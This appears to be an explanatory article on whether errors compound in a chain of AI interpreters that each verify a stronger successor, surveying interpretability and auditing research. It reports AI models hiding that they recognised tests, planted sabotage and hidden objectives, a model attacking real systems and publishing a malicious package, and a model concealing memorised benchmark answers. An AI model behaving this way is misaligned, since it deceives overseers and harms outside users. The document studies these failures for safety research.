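# Do errors multiply when each AI model is verified by the one before it?

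## What a chain of AI interpreters is

A chain of AI interpreters is a proposed method for checking AI models that are too complex for people to examine directly. People verify only the first model, which can explain the internal workings of other models. This interpreter examines a stronger model and decides whether it is fit to do the same job. If the stronger model passes, it examines a still stronger one, and so on.

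The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a model as well as what it outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers write the procedure by which a model learns but do not specify what it learns. The result is a network of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

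### Features, circuits and explanations

When a language model reads text, each layer of the network turns the text into long lists of numbers, called the model's activations. Each number is the activity of one neuron. Interpreting a network one neuron at a time often works poorly, because many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. A well-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

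Many researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature usually means a weighted combination of neurons that tracks one recognisable thing. A circuit is a set of such parts, linked by cause and effect, that carries out some task. One well-known circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. One part records which word came before each word, and another finds the last place where the current word appeared and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) divides the field's work into describing features and connecting them into circuits.

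An explanation of a feature is a testable claim, which may be about what activates the feature or about how the model's output changes when a researcher turns the feature up or switches it off. A good explanation of one may not explain the other. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but there is no simple description of the text that activates it.

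### The automated pipeline

There are too many features for people to describe by hand, as the title of that paper suggests. In 2023 researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2, and most later systems use the same approach. The version Paulo and colleagues built has four steps.

1. **Extract the features.** They ran ten million tokens of text (words or pieces of words) through the model and recorded its activations. A second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, rewrote each list of activations as a much longer list with fewer than 60 entries different from zero. The autoencoder has learned to do this so that it can rebuild the original list from the sparse one. Each entry in the long list counts as a feature.
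2. **Write a description.** For each feature, another language model saw 40 short excerpts in which the feature was active, with the relevant words marked. One feature was active on phrases about returning, retreating and regression. The model described it as responding to verbs and prepositions of movement or change, often a return or a reversal.
3. **Predict.** A scoring model received the description and a fresh set of excerpts, and had to say which of them would activate the feature.
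4. **Score the match.** The researchers compared those predictions with the recorded activations.

There are several ways to do the last two steps. The oldest is simulation, in which the scoring model predicts how active the feature will be at every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In detection, the scoring model only judges whether an excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate the feature. These three methods test what activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues added a fourth, intervention scoring, which tests what the feature does. They increase the feature's activity while the model writes, then measure whether the scoring model finds the description more probable given the resulting text.

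Paulo and colleagues estimate that the pipeline can describe a million features for only $200, but its scores need to be read with care. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of the procedure one at a time and found that choices that shouldn't matter often mattered most. For one small model, the random draw of example excerpts accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. A high score is evidence that one description fits one sample of text, which is much weaker than a measurement of the interpreter's accuracy.

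In this pipeline, the describing model sees only the excerpts researchers give it and cannot ask for more. Interpretability agents can gather more evidence themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes systems that form a hypothesis about a component, design an experiment to test it, and revise the hypothesis based on the result. An agent that suspects that a component tracks people's names might swap the names in a sentence and check whether the component's activity changes with them.

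Not every system called an agent has this freedom. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), one model coordinates two specialists, one that extracts features and one that explains them, and the coordinator's instructions forbid it to invent its own tasks. An interpreter in a chain would need this freedom, since nobody can specify the right experiments in advance for a model that nobody can interpret. But freer agents are harder to grade, because their findings vary from run to run and there is often no known right answer to compare them with.

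### From M1 to M2 to M3

The interpreters in the chain are called M1, M2, and so on, in order. People verify M1 directly. M1 then examines M2, describes its features and circuits, and judges whether it is fit to be the next interpreter. M2 is unfit if it contains a disqualifying mechanism, meaning something inside it that would undermine its work as an examiner, such as a circuit that leads it to misreport what it finds in its own successors. If M1 rejects M2, the developers have to repair or replace M2 before the chain can continue.

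A link is a step in which an accepted interpreter examines the next model. Link 1 runs from M1 to M2, link 2 from M2 to M3, and a chain of ten links ends at M11. The human check on M1 comes before link 1 and is not a link.

The main reason to build such a chain is that human review alone will eventually fall short. In 2023, Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligent AI (making it reliably pursue the aims people intend). He told his interviewer, Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that once AI systems do the work of millions of people, nobody will be able to look at all of it, and those who try will miss important bugs. He planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it work out how to align "the next iteration of itself", which would then take on harder problems. He also wanted people to stay involved throughout, even after they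 could no longer understand everything the systems were doing.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) traces this kind of bootstrapping to proposals from 2018 such as recursive reward modeling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, which then help train more powerful ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, find the same idea in half a dozen research programmes, including 2025 plans from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They call the general scheme nested scalable oversight. Trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones, which become the trusted models at the next step.

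In most of these proposals, the stronger model is trained on the weaker model's judgments. In a chain of interpreters, M1 need not train M2. It inspects M2's internals and bases its verdict on what it finds there. This is attractive because the inspection might expose a model that behaves well only because it has recognised a test.

### Trust goes forward, reports come back

Trust moves forward along the chain, and verdicts move back. People accept M4 because M3 approved it, and they accept M3's verdict because M2 approved M3. Nobody has to understand M4 for this to work. Only the verdict moves back up the chain, and it is no more reliable than the interpreter that gave it.

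M3 could pass its account of how M4 works directly back to people, which would put them in the position of a lay reader with a single expert. Researchers have studied a version of this arrangement called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises the experiments. When the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse than when they watched two models argue opposite sides. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

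Alternatively, the report could pass through M2 and then M1, each restating it for a weaker reader. That might make it easier to follow, but each restatement would probably lose detail. M1 would also have trouble checking the result against M4, since M2 and M3 are only needed because M1 can't read M4 itself.

An explanation that suits a model may not suit a person. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) presents data-analysis tools whose output is meant for AI agents rather than people, and grades them by testing language models instead of human readers. Four data-science agents did between 8% and 73% better on a benchmark with these tools than with standard ones. The tools are an early example of explanation designed for AI readers, though they interpret data rather than the insides of other models.

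Forward trust can therefore be sound even when the reports are useless to people. For example, M3's verdict on M4 may be correct even though M3 can't explain it in terms anyone can follow. A fluent report can also accompany a wrong verdict. Whether errors multiply depends mainly on trust, because a wrong verdict installs an unfit examiner and every later verdict depends on it. A garbled report misinforms its readers but doesn't add a new model to the chain. In a human audit, people inspect the examined model or test its explanation themselves, without relying on the chain's earlier verdicts, so reading a report doesn't count as one.

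### How far practice has got

Nobody appears to have published a chain of even two interpretability links. Existing work covers only single steps. A chain needs a weaker model to explain a stronger one, but Paulo and colleagues note that the usual approach has a larger model explain a smaller one. Their own describing model had 70 billion parameters, and the models it described had eight and nine billion.

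Some people think this is feasible. In a November 2026 LessWrong forum post, *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt asserts that weaker models can interpret larger ones. The post appeals to the platonic representation hypothesis, the conjecture that different models come to represent the world in similar ways. If the conjecture holds, many of M2's representations should resemble M1's. It gives less reason to expect that M1 can interpret what M2 has learned and M1 has not, which is the part people most need interpreted.

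The closest thing to a link in real use may be a tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model under examination, one to put an activation into words and the other to rebuild the activation from those words. Anthropic used the tool in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers backed up these findings with independent methods. Because the interpreter starts as a copy of the model it examines, the two begin equally capable. This is closer to a link than GPT-4 interpreting the weaker GPT-2, but in the chain a weaker model would interpret a stronger one.

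The closest theoretical work is by Engels and colleagues, who set weaker "Guard" models against stronger "Houdini" models in four games. In one, the Guard had to spot a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in code. The Guard does not examine its opponent's internals in any of the games. The models played only single steps. The researchers then calculated how several steps in a row would fare, and they caution that real steps may depend on one another in ways that compound or reduce errors.

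### Certifying that something is absent

Two of the teams best placed to build an interpreter have scaled back their earlier goal of understanding models completely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared that goal to an MRI precise enough to reveal all of a model's inner workings.

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had moved away from this goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) were disappointed with the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work, and judged that a nearly complete account of a model was still far out of reach. They now pick specific safety problems and use the simplest method that works. The successes they cite came from what they call "highly-incomplete but useful" understanding.

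Anthropic had one of those successes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become good at telling when it was being tested. Researchers found the direction in its activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Anthropic's team made a similar shift a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to fully understand models' mechanisms, but has moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One practical reason Lindsey gives is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so monitors that read only their words may catch less. Another is that recent incidents of unwanted behaviour need investigating. Neither team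 claims that full understanding is impossible.

For most safety work this is a sensible tradeoff. Someone who suspects a model of hiding something only needs to find it once, and a partial account may be enough for that. Verification in the chain is harder, because M1 can pass M2 only if it concludes that M2 contains no disqualifying mechanism anywhere, and a gap in M1's account could hide one. Neel Nanda, who heads the DeepMind team, said in an interview on "the race to read AI minds" that he saw no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability.

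The standard pipeline shows how such gaps arise. In the larger of two autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues used on one model, 15% of the features never became active in ten million tokens of text, so the describing model had no examples to work from. With text closer to what the model had trained on, the share fell to 1%. Most of these features are probably harmless, but a mechanism that activates only on a rare trigger would look the same. How many such features an examiner misses depends on how well it guesses which text will activate them.

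*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field misread its early evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. The essay had a mixed reception. A Newsroom America report on it (2026) cites an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the top models.

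The two claims are about slightly different things, because someone can know what a neuron responds to without knowing what the network does with it. If Cammarata is right about whole circuits as well as single neurons, people could interpret models further up the chain themselves, and a verdict of "nothing there" could rest on something close to a full search. At present, a pass means only that the interpreter looked and found nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the interpreter finds problems that exist.

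## Missed mechanisms and false explanations

A missed mechanism is one that is present in the examined model but absent from the interpreter's account of it. A false explanation is an accepted account that gets a component's function wrong. Barez and colleagues cover both when they list false confidence from "partial or incorrect understanding" among the risks of interpretability.

Either error is possible when explaining one well-studied circuit. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to 18 attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another, and sorted them into six groups by job. Three groups together detect that "John" has appeared twice. A fourth directs attention away from "John". The fifth, the "name movers", copies the remaining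 name to the end of the sentence. The sixth, the "negative name movers", makes the model less likely to predict that name, perhaps to limit overconfident mistakes.

Suppose an interpreter describes the first five jobs correctly but never mentions the negative name movers. It has missed a mechanism, even though everything it says is true. Now suppose another interpreter describes all six jobs but puts one of the three heads that detect duplicates in the wrong group. That label is false, but no mechanism is missing, because the account still includes duplicate detection through the other two heads, which are labeled correctly.

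An interpreter can also make both errors at once. If it mistakes the negative name movers for ordinary name movers, it mislabels two heads and misses the mechanism that lowers the model's confidence. This is worse in one respect than only missing the mechanism, because people have little reason to re-examine a head that already has a label.

### From a wrong account to a wrong verdict

Most errors don't affect the chain. M1 could misdescribe every feature that M2 uses for cooking recipes and still judge M2 correctly. An error matters when it concerns a disqualifying mechanism or something that M1 mistakes for one.

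A missed mechanism can lead to a wrong pass. For example, M2 may have a circuit that makes it misreport what it finds in its successors, and M1 passes M2 because it never finds that circuit. A miss can also cause a wrong rejection if M1 overlooks a safeguard. M1 might find a circuit that produces false statements but miss a second circuit that restricts the first to writing fiction. False explanations can cause either error too. M1 may find the misreporting circuit and label it as error correction, or it may find a harmless feature that tracks lying in other people's text and label it as M2's own intention to lie.

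Wrong rejections waste time and money, but developers have a fair chance of discovering them. When M1 rejects M2, developers will try to repair the component M1 flagged, and they may well find that nothing was wrong with it. After a wrong pass, they move on to M3 without a similar reason to re-examine M2.

A missed mechanism is also harder to notice than a false explanation, because researchers can test an explanation. If an attention head really copies names, for example, switching it off should make the right name less likely. To find a mechanism they have missed, researchers can only guess at inputs that might activate it.

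Anthropic encountered both errors in 2026. Four Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises that a faulty set-up had left connected to the internet. One, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where most Python software comes from, and 15 systems installed it. The company's first explanation, on July 30, was that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written this in its reasoning.

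Researchers then tested that explanation by re-running Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model more readily acknowledged possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In its later assessment, Anthropic attributed the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had said.

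Only an accident exposed the miss. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Rereading the audit reports would not have revealed the gap, because they covered only situations somebody had thought of.

### Three different rates

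People who quote an error rate for an interpreter may mean any of three things.

The **error per explanation** is the share of an interpreter's explanations that are false. The corresponding figure for misses is the share of the model's mechanisms that the interpreter's account leaves out.

Each verdict passes or rejects a model, so the **error per verdict** has two parts. One is the miss rate, the probability that a link passes a model that has a disqualifying mechanism. The other is the probability that a link rejects a fit model. An interpreter can lower one by letting the other rise, and it can reduce its miss rate to zero by rejecting every model.

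The **per-link failure rate** is the probability, given a sound interpreter, that an unsound model arises at the next link and gets through. It therefore depends on the developers as well as the interpreter:

per-link failure rate = probability that the next model is unsound × miss rate

If one candidate in ten were unsound and the interpreter passed one in five of those, 2% of all candidates would be unsound and still pass. If every candidate were unsound, the same interpreter would have a rate of 20%. This is the rate that matters in a chain, and it can't be measured by auditing the interpreter alone because it also depends on how many candidates are unsound.

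The error rate per verdict can be very different from the error rate per explanation. An interpreter that describes a million features with 99% accuracy writes 10,000 false labels, but its verdict on the model may still be right if none of them concerns anything important. Even a single false label could make the verdict wrong if it hides a mechanism that should have disqualified the model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when they tested Anthropic's own procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations, summarised each one and wrote an overall report on each model. The agent almost always flagged sabotage correctly in its summaries, but it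 flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. It overlooked the evidence against the other two among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour.

A human reviewer, Samuel Bowman, corrected this by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. He does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, and he classified all five models correctly within two hours. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one, and each benign model less than 50%. That is a success, though a benign model rated a little under 50% would still have delayed a real release while somebody followed up the warning signs.

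### How often explanations are wrong

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Tal Haklay and colleagues compared an AI interpreter with human experts. They collected six published circuit analyses, including the one about Mary and John, covering models from GPT-2 to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components in each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It could see which words a head attended to and which next words its output favoured, and it could swap in the head's activity from a different sentence to test whether the prediction changed. It used these tools an average of 14 times per component. GPT-5 then judged which of the experts' descriptions each of the agent's descriptions matched.

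The agent agreed with the experts fairly well on most measures, but seldom perfectly. A simpler system that received one fixed batch of results and answered in a single pass did about as well. The researchers supplied the list of components, whereas an interpreter in a chain would first have to find the circuit. The test is therefore informative about false explanations but provides very little evidence about missed mechanisms.

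Claude had also read the published answers. When asked directly, without any experimental results, it could list the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit by number and describe their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so a reader of the results would not have suspected that it already knew the circuit. On another task, tracking which object was in which box, Claude denied knowing the published findings and then guessed a broadly similar mechanism from one example.

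To find out how much of the agent's performance came from memory, Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental results before the agent saw them. Accuracy held up under moderate scrambling but fell substantially once more than 70% of each result was noise, so the agent was evidently using the evidence, at least in part. This test doesn't show how well the agent would do on a circuit that nobody has described, and the circuits that M1 most needs to find in M2 would all be of that kind.

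The human answers had problems too. One head in a small model called Pythia-160M had been labeled a "previous-token head" in published work, which means it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently support this label. When the researchers checked 150 new pieces of text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of them.

A larger discrepancy appeared in the box-tracking circuit, where, according to the published account, 40 heads fetch the right object. Over 500 examples, 28 of the 40 attended most strongly to the right object less than half the time. For one of them, the output favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of cases. The label may still be a reasonable summary of what the group does together, but it is false for some of the individual heads. An interpreter that pointed this out would get a lower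 score for disagreeing with the experts.

When there is no published answer, people have to judge the explanations themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for doing this at scale and sorted failures by cause. They took 16,384 features from one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B, each with explanations from three language models. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours putting features into five categories. They labelled between 138 and 168 items by hand, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest.

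| Category | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| Well-explained | Nothing: the explanations fit the examples |
| Missed syntax | The explanations leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared prefix |
| Missed context | The explanations leave out a shared topic, domain or tone |
| Noisy activation | The feature responds to unrelated things, so there is no pattern to explain |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary |

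By these estimates, 45% to 51% of the features were well-explained. The two "missed" categories, which are small-scale versions of a missed mechanism, together made up only 5% to 9%. Nearly all the other failures were noisy activations, where the explaining models described a pattern that was not there. Better explaining models would not fix this, because the fault is in how the autoencoder divided up the model's activity.

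Automatic scores mostly failed to catch these false explanations. When Kim and colleagues replaced the experts with fixed score thresholds, the procedure classified 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and identified 10% as noisy, while the experts had identified 67% to 87%.

Methods that check one explanation at a time cannot detect incoherent splitting. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and another responded to "state". Each description looked fine alone. One of the experts noticed only when reading the two side by side that the first feature covered the prefix with one arbitrary exception, the word "state". An interpreter relying on the first feature to track the prefix would miss that common word.

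These percentages are uncertain. The researchers compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had judged with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement across all categories, the experts' hand labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, while the labels that the classifier had extended scored below 0.30. The reference set leans towards hard cases, which lowers the scores. Still, interpretability experts often disagreed about whether an explanation was right. One of them read the AI explanations before the examples and later reversed three rejections, which the researchers attributed to anchoring. Reading someone else's explanation first may make an examiner more likely to see it in the data.

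### How often auditors find planted flaws

Measuring the miss rate requires a different kind of test, in which someone already knows what there is to find. Researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. The flaws are usually behavioural, and auditors may use any method to find them, including talking to the model.

In the best-known game of this kind, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams discovered it. People did worse in a later game with models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and could not identify them from their inputs and outputs alone. It is hard to gather statistics from games with human auditors, because experts are scarce and each can play only once before knowing the answer.

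In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the Marks game to an AI agent with tools for conversation, for searching the training data and for interpretability. A single run found the hidden objective 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the figure to 42%. They had also used this game while developing the agent, so even 42% may overstate its ability. A second agent, which tried to provoke bad behaviour across hundreds of conversations, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read its output. A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had specified in advance, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Knowing what to look for evidently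 helps a great deal, but M1 would not have that knowledge.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) greatly enlarged the set of test models. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated for a fixed length of time and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

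The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best tool, which had a second model write many different openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The continuations sometimes included material from the target's training. The average success rate across tools was 22.2% on the hardest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Success also varied widely between behaviours. Using conversation alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and a tendency to defer to mistaken users in 17.

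Overall, none of the tools that examine a model's internals matched the best conversational tools, which is a problem for a chain that depends on them. On the easiest group of models they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with the stronger training against confessing they lowered it by three or four percentage points. They did help in some cases. One planted model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only one run out of 16 without a sparse autoencoder, but in eight when it had one.

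In some of the failures, the agents had correct evidence but still missed the planted behaviour. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder found features about competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic coding questions and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the habit. In another case, the agents had summaries describing the planted behaviour, a model growing steadily more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but missed it because they mistook it for sycophancy.

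One tool altered a model's activity in a direction associated with honesty, which often made the model admit to faults it did not have. The agent spent its time investigating these false confessions, so its success rate fell to 22.3%.

### Why these are only rough estimates of a miss rate

Subtracting 35.5% from 100% gives a miss rate of 64.5%, but using that number in a model of the chain would be a mistake.

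Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a behaviour with a short burst of narrow training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model. A flaw that developed throughout training might be spread more widely. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a limitation of their models, and Bricken and colleagues warn that artificial behaviours may be unrepresentative. The Anthropic incidents are a single case, but they involve a natural flaw, and the audits gave no warning of its severity.

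The AuditBench agent also had an easier task than M1 would have, because it knew there was something to find and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a model that had none. An examiner that reported ten suspicions about every model could score well on this test but would be useless as a link in the chain, because it would never pass anything. The Treutlein experiment included only two benign models. All three of its saboteurs were caught, but with so few, the true miss rate could still be anywhere from zero to quite high.

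Claude Haiku 4.5 was also auditing an older and weaker model, whereas M1 would be auditing a stronger one, and M2 might be better at hiding things than M1 was at finding them.

The examiners also look worse than they are because the answer keys for planted flaws contain errors, much as the experts' circuit labels do. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. A model passed if it showed its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven of the 13 passed. The AuditBench team had reported that all 56 of its main models displayed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama, so the flaws are probably present to some degree. But an auditor who misses a flaw that rarely shows has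 made only a small mistake.

The auditing models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are also old by now, and Anthropic has since produced Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer agents would surely do better on the same 56 targets. In the chain, however, newer auditors would examine newer models, so the miss rate might not fall even if both improved.

Given these limitations, the evidence supports only an order-of-magnitude estimate. AI auditors from 2025 and early 2026, working alone, missed planted flaws in tens of percent of attempts. People working with them did considerably better, but on a very small number of cases. No one appears to have measured how often a weaker interpreter passes a stronger model whose disqualifying mechanism arose naturally.

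### Nanda's case against certainty

Even with better measurements, there might be a limit that no amount of testing removes. Neel Nanda doubts that we can get robust guarantees, including a guarantee that an advanced model is free of deception. He once thought interpretability could reliably provide this, because a deceptive model can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes should be much harder. Many people find this argument persuasive. Nanda still accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he objects that people hold those tests to a strict standard without applying it to interpretability.

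Several of Nanda's reasons concern missed mechanisms. Concepts can be spread across many neurons in ways that today's tools only partly capture. Models also seem to contain a clean, understandable portion and a long tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that something as important as deception would be in the clean portion, but admits he cannot be sure. Researchers have no ground truth to measure progress against. A capable model might even learn to arrange its computations so that the available tools cannot read them.

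Nanda considers proving a negative the hardest problem. Someone who finds no deception circuit has to say how much of the model they understood, and nobody knows whether 99%, or even 99.99%, would be enough. He is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out.

He still wants people to use interpretability, as one layer of defence among several. A method that misses a lot is still useful if it catches cases that other methods miss. Simple detectors for known dangerous features take little enough compute to run all the time, and they can trigger a slower check when they fire. Interpretability can also make behavioural tests more trustworthy, for instance by altering a model's internal representation of whether it is being tested, and it can suggest explanations for strange behaviour that researchers then confirm by other means.

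In a pure chain of interpreters, whether M2 becomes the next examiner depends only on M1's verdict. Nanda trusts interpretability least when it is used this way. Treating the verdict as one signal among several would be closer to his advice, but people would then need behavioural tests that still worked on models far more capable than they are.

Nanda's argument has an exception that defenders of the chain can use. He is forecasting what human researchers will achieve with current approaches. He thinks vast numbers of capable AI systems could plausibly work on interpretability before superintelligence arrives, and he says he cannot reason well about what would happen then. Such systems could inspect every feature of a model, and they might discover methods that people have not thought of. Inspecting more features would leave fewer unexamined, but it would not by itself show when the search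 was complete, so the defenders are relying mainly on the new methods.

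## The argument that errors multiply

Suppose interpreters improve so much that a link rarely fails. A long chain might still be unreliable, because it gives rare failures many chances to happen. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Every link can fail. Even with a sound interpreter, there is some probability p_k that an unsound model arises at link k and passes.
2. The last model is trustworthy only if every link held.
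3. Nobody finds and undoes a failure later.

If all three are true, the probability that a chain of n links has held is a product:

probability that the chain held = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The accumulated error is one minus this product. If people might have been wrong about M1, that adds another factor, but we assume for now that M1 is sound. Engels and colleagues calculate the success of nested oversight in the same way, by multiplying the overseer's chances of winning at each step.

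The reasoning is about two hundred years old. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), warned that an event depending on a series of very likely steps "may become extremely improbable". He compared this to looking through panes of glass, where a fairly small number of panes can hide an object that is clear through one.

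### Ten links at 5%

Suppose each new model in a chain of ten links has a 20% chance of containing a disqualifying mechanism, and each interpreter has a 25% chance of missing it. These figures are illustrative, although AI auditors have missed planted flaws at least 25% of the time. Each link then has a 20% × 25% = 5% chance of failing. The chance that all ten links hold is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, so the accumulated error is 40.1%.

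This assumes that when an interpreter rejects an unsound model, the developers replace it with a sound one. If the replacement might be unsound too, the rate per link is slightly above 5%.

The formula uses 5% rather than the 25% miss rate because a miss can happen only when a new model is unsound, and in the example four out of five are sound. Using 25% would give an accumulated error of 94%, which would be right only if every new model were unsound. Halving either the 20% of models that are unsound, by training better models, or the 25% miss rate, by building better interpreters, cuts the accumulated error to 22.4%.

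A constant failure rate gives the chain a half-life, the number of links after which it has a 50% chance of having failed. At 5% per link, the half-life is 13.5 links. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same idea to explain why AI agents do worse on longer tasks. He found that a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person fitted the agents' results fairly well on one set of research and engineering tasks.

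A constant rate also means that a chain that has held for ten links is just as likely to fail at the next link as one that has only started. The chain stops being dependable long before its half-life. At 5% per link, the chance that it has held drops below 80% at the fifth link.

| Per-link failure rate | Miss rate, if 20% of new models are unsound | Accumulated error after 10 links | After 50 links | Half-life |
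|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 40.1% | 92.3% | 13.5 links |
| 1% | 5% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 69 links |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 693 links |

To keep the accumulated error over ten links to 1%, the developers would need a failure rate of about 0.1% per link. If a fifth of new models were still unsound, the interpreters could miss at most one disqualifying mechanism in 200, whereas in the example they miss one in four.

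The half-life in years depends on how often developers add a link. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated rounds of oversight in which the half-life is proportional to the time between rounds. By the same reasoning, a developer who added a link every six months would reach 13.5 links in just under seven years, while one who added a link every month would reach 13.5 in just over a year.

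### When links are not independent

The product is correct even when the links are not independent, as long as each p_k is conditional on the outcomes of the earlier links. Real links would not be independent. M5 and M6 might come from the same company and learn from much of the same data, so a mechanism that fools one could well fool the other.

Laplace's essay gives an example with three urns, A, B and C. Two contain only white balls and one contains only black balls, but nobody knows which is which. The chance of drawing a white ball from C is 2/3. If that happens, the black balls must be in A or B, so the chance of then drawing a white ball from B is 1/2. The chance of both is 2/3 × 1/2, or 1/3. Multiplying 2/3 by 2/3 would give 4/9, which is wrong because drawing a white ball from C changes the chance of drawing one from B.

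For the chain, p_k must be the failure rate at link k *given that all earlier links held*. The product is then exact, however strongly the links depend on one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for the chance that an AI agent completes a long task. It treats the simpler version, in which every step has the same independent chance of success, only as a baseline.

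The argument's weak point is the source of its rates. To measure p₅, testers might give a sound interpreter a set of models with planted mechanisms and count how many it passes. They would also have to estimate how often new models are unsound. Both figures would describe the models the testers used, and the model that reaches link 5 may be quite different. That model results from four earlier rounds of development and examination, and nobody can repeat those rounds hundreds of times to see what models they produce.

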